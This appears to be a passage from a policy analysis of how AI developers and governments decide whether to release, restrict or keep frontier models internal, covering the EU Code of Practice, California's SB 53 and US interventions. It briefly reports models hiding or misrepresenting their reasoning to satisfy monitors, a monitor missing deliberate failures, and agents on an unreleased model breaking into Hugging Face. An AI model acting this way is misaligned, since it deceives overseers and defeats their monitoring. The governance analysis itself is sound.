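The Fairwind partners' version of Argon had no cyber guardrails, so they could not have tested the guardrails by using it. Their work could show how capable Argon was and what an attacker might do with it, but evidence that the guardrails would work had to come from the people Google asked to attack them.

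The head start for defenders was also short. Zorz reports that Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world, but that Google did not say whether anyone had patched it. Even if the supplier wrote a fix immediately, many hospitals would probably need more than 13 days to install it. On 13 October Google also announced it was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind. The new partners could get a less restricted model, but they had no head start on Argon.

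Google seems to be making restricted release a regular stage. On 28 October it introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which is better than Argon at patching the flaws it finds. It planned to offer Carbon through Fairwind later that week, according to *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). If Google never states what result would keep a model at that stage, the stage could become a fixed waiting period.

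Anthropic's split between the Fable and Mythos forms is less like a delay. According to SecurityBuzz, Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards in Mythos for vetted defenders and government partners. The public first got Fable in June, but Anthropic has not opened Mythos to everyone. OpenAI likewise limited certain abilities in GPT-6 Astra instead of holding back the whole model.

A lasting split in access can protect the public for longer than a two-week delay, but it depends more on the filters. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards may be able to use abilities Anthropic meant to keep for Mythos users. A delay protects people well, but only while it lasts. Google used both for Argon, with a short delay followed by guardrails.

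### Models that stay inside the company

Internal-only use is a stricter middle verdict, in which the developer keeps using the model but does not release it to customers. This differs from cancelling the model. According to Mills's report on Gemini, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems.

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether the companies should normally restrict their strongest models to internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop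 training new models.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common this view is. Public evidence supports some of its technical claims. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to satisfy monitors. OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra, in which a monitor missed most of the deliberate failures, is consistent with this.

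OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

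Anthropic is right about internal use. Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but thieves can still steal the weights, and the model itself can cause damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Staff may also give an internal model access to valuable systems, including those they use to build its successors.

Internal-only use can also reduce outside scrutiny. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model used only inside the company may never get one. Anthropic's risk reports partly make up for this because they cover some internal models as well as public ones.

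Some insiders see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models private and sell products built with them. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Everyone could read the proof, though only Anthropic had the model. The arrangement would spread some of the benefits, but a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could study or match. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and more secrecy would make that harder to detect.

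A company can treat internal use as a series of small releases, each with its own check. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes quick tests before a company gives a model to new teams, connects it to new tools or uses it to run significant internal operations. If a result is borderline, the company could, for example, keep the model away from the systems that train other models while a small team continues to study it.

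### Who inside the company can refuse

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have a leading say over releases, though OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. Google has not named the body that approves its releases. Chief executives are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an additional check. The trust is separate from Anthropic's ordinary shareholders and helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly.

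The power over reviewers is useful because a trust that heard only from management could end up relying on summaries from the levels below, as NASA's senior officials did. An outside reviewer can look at the evidence and disagree, as METR did about Anthropic's AI research threshold.

But the new powers let the trust ask for a review but don't let it stop a release. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so a model could be in use long before a review of the relevant report is finished. The trust could respond through its choice of directors, but that is a slow way to settle a single borderline result.

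Employees can also report breaches of Anthropic's safety rules. In March 2026 the company published an update to its policy on such reports, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. A policy like this works best when the safety rules are definite. Under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee could have complained that Anthropic had failed to show a model was far enough below a threshold. It is harder to report someone for a judgment that the current version allows them to make.

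Outside testers can also influence a decision, although the developer usually chooses when to involve them. Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Google used independent testers for Argon, but they only supplied evidence, and Google made the decision.

### What the EU Code requires when a risk is not acceptable

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires more than testing. A developer must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify those criteria. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards. If the risk is still not acceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding.

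METR's template shows how a developer might apply this. Its sample cyber tier covers a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The template sets two main conditions for such a model. Before developing it, the developer must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. The developer must also check outside users' identities before giving them access to the advanced cyber abilities. Vetted access is therefore one of the safeguards that can make a release acceptable.

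The margin of error a developer allows for determines how it classifies a borderline result. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on six-hour challenges in tests. If the developer allows for an error of 50%, the true figure could be as high as nine hours, so it should treat the model as having reached the eight-hour tier. If it allows for only 25%, the upper limit is 7.5 hours and the model stays below that tier.

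The developer proposes the tiers, the acceptance criteria and the margin, so two companies could follow the Code and reach different decisions about the same model. METR doesn't believe its sample framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The template also exempts developers from giving outside evaluators access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A company that used this exemption too freely could miss a dangerous change. Google's decision not to fully reassess its two Flash models raises the same problem.

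The Code still improves on a purely internal policy because a developer must explain its reasoning to a regulator. It must write a model report before putting a model on the market and give the report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026, but it does not seem to have fined a frontier developer yet.

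### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from internal use, so the law applies even to models they haven't released.

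SB 53 does not define how much risk is acceptable, and it gives California no power to approve or refuse a release. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones, because a promise to consider a "cannot rule out" result carefully is much harder to break than a promise to apply a particular safeguard. The complaint against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of a specific promise, and no public penalty seems to have followed.

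OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026) to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. The company still manages the most serious risks under its Preparedness Framework, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies only the "relevant parts" of that approach to legal duties. If a future complaint concerned a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might argue that SB 53 did not cover that promise.

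### What the US government can do

The US government has a voluntary process for seeing models before release, and Google took part in it for Argon. Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test the models and suggest improvements, but it could not veto a release.

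Government testers may know things a company doesn't, such as which groups are trying to build a weapon. A voluntary review can therefore improve a borderline decision even if the testers can't veto the release. But it gives little protection against a developer that declines to take part or rejects the advice.

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government restricted access to them without the company's agreement. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the reported reasons included concern about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling for a reversal. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

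The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) calls the episode a "weekslong ban". The episode is the clearest case so far of an outsider stopping the use of a frontier model, but it was a poor example for routine checks to follow. The government acted after the launch, when customers already had access, and vetted defenders lost their tools along with everyone else. A review before release could have dealt with the general-use model and the vetted version separately.

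Congress could instead pass a law giving the government a narrower power, to block a model only after persuading a court. A judge could require officials to produce evidence and could limit an order to the dangerous version of the model.

The handling of borderline results would depend heavily on the standard of proof. If officials had to show that a catastrophe was imminent, a finding that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability would rarely meet that standard, so the model would stay on the market while the evidence was uncertain. Anthropic's own rule in 2025 put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

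A law that involved the courts could still give the government time to investigate. For example, it might let officials impose a two-week hold based on strong but incomplete evidence, which would lapse unless a judge extended it. Vetted defenders could keep their access during the hold. Even a short hold would have drawbacks, as the security leaders argued in June, so the law would also need to limit how often officials could renew it.
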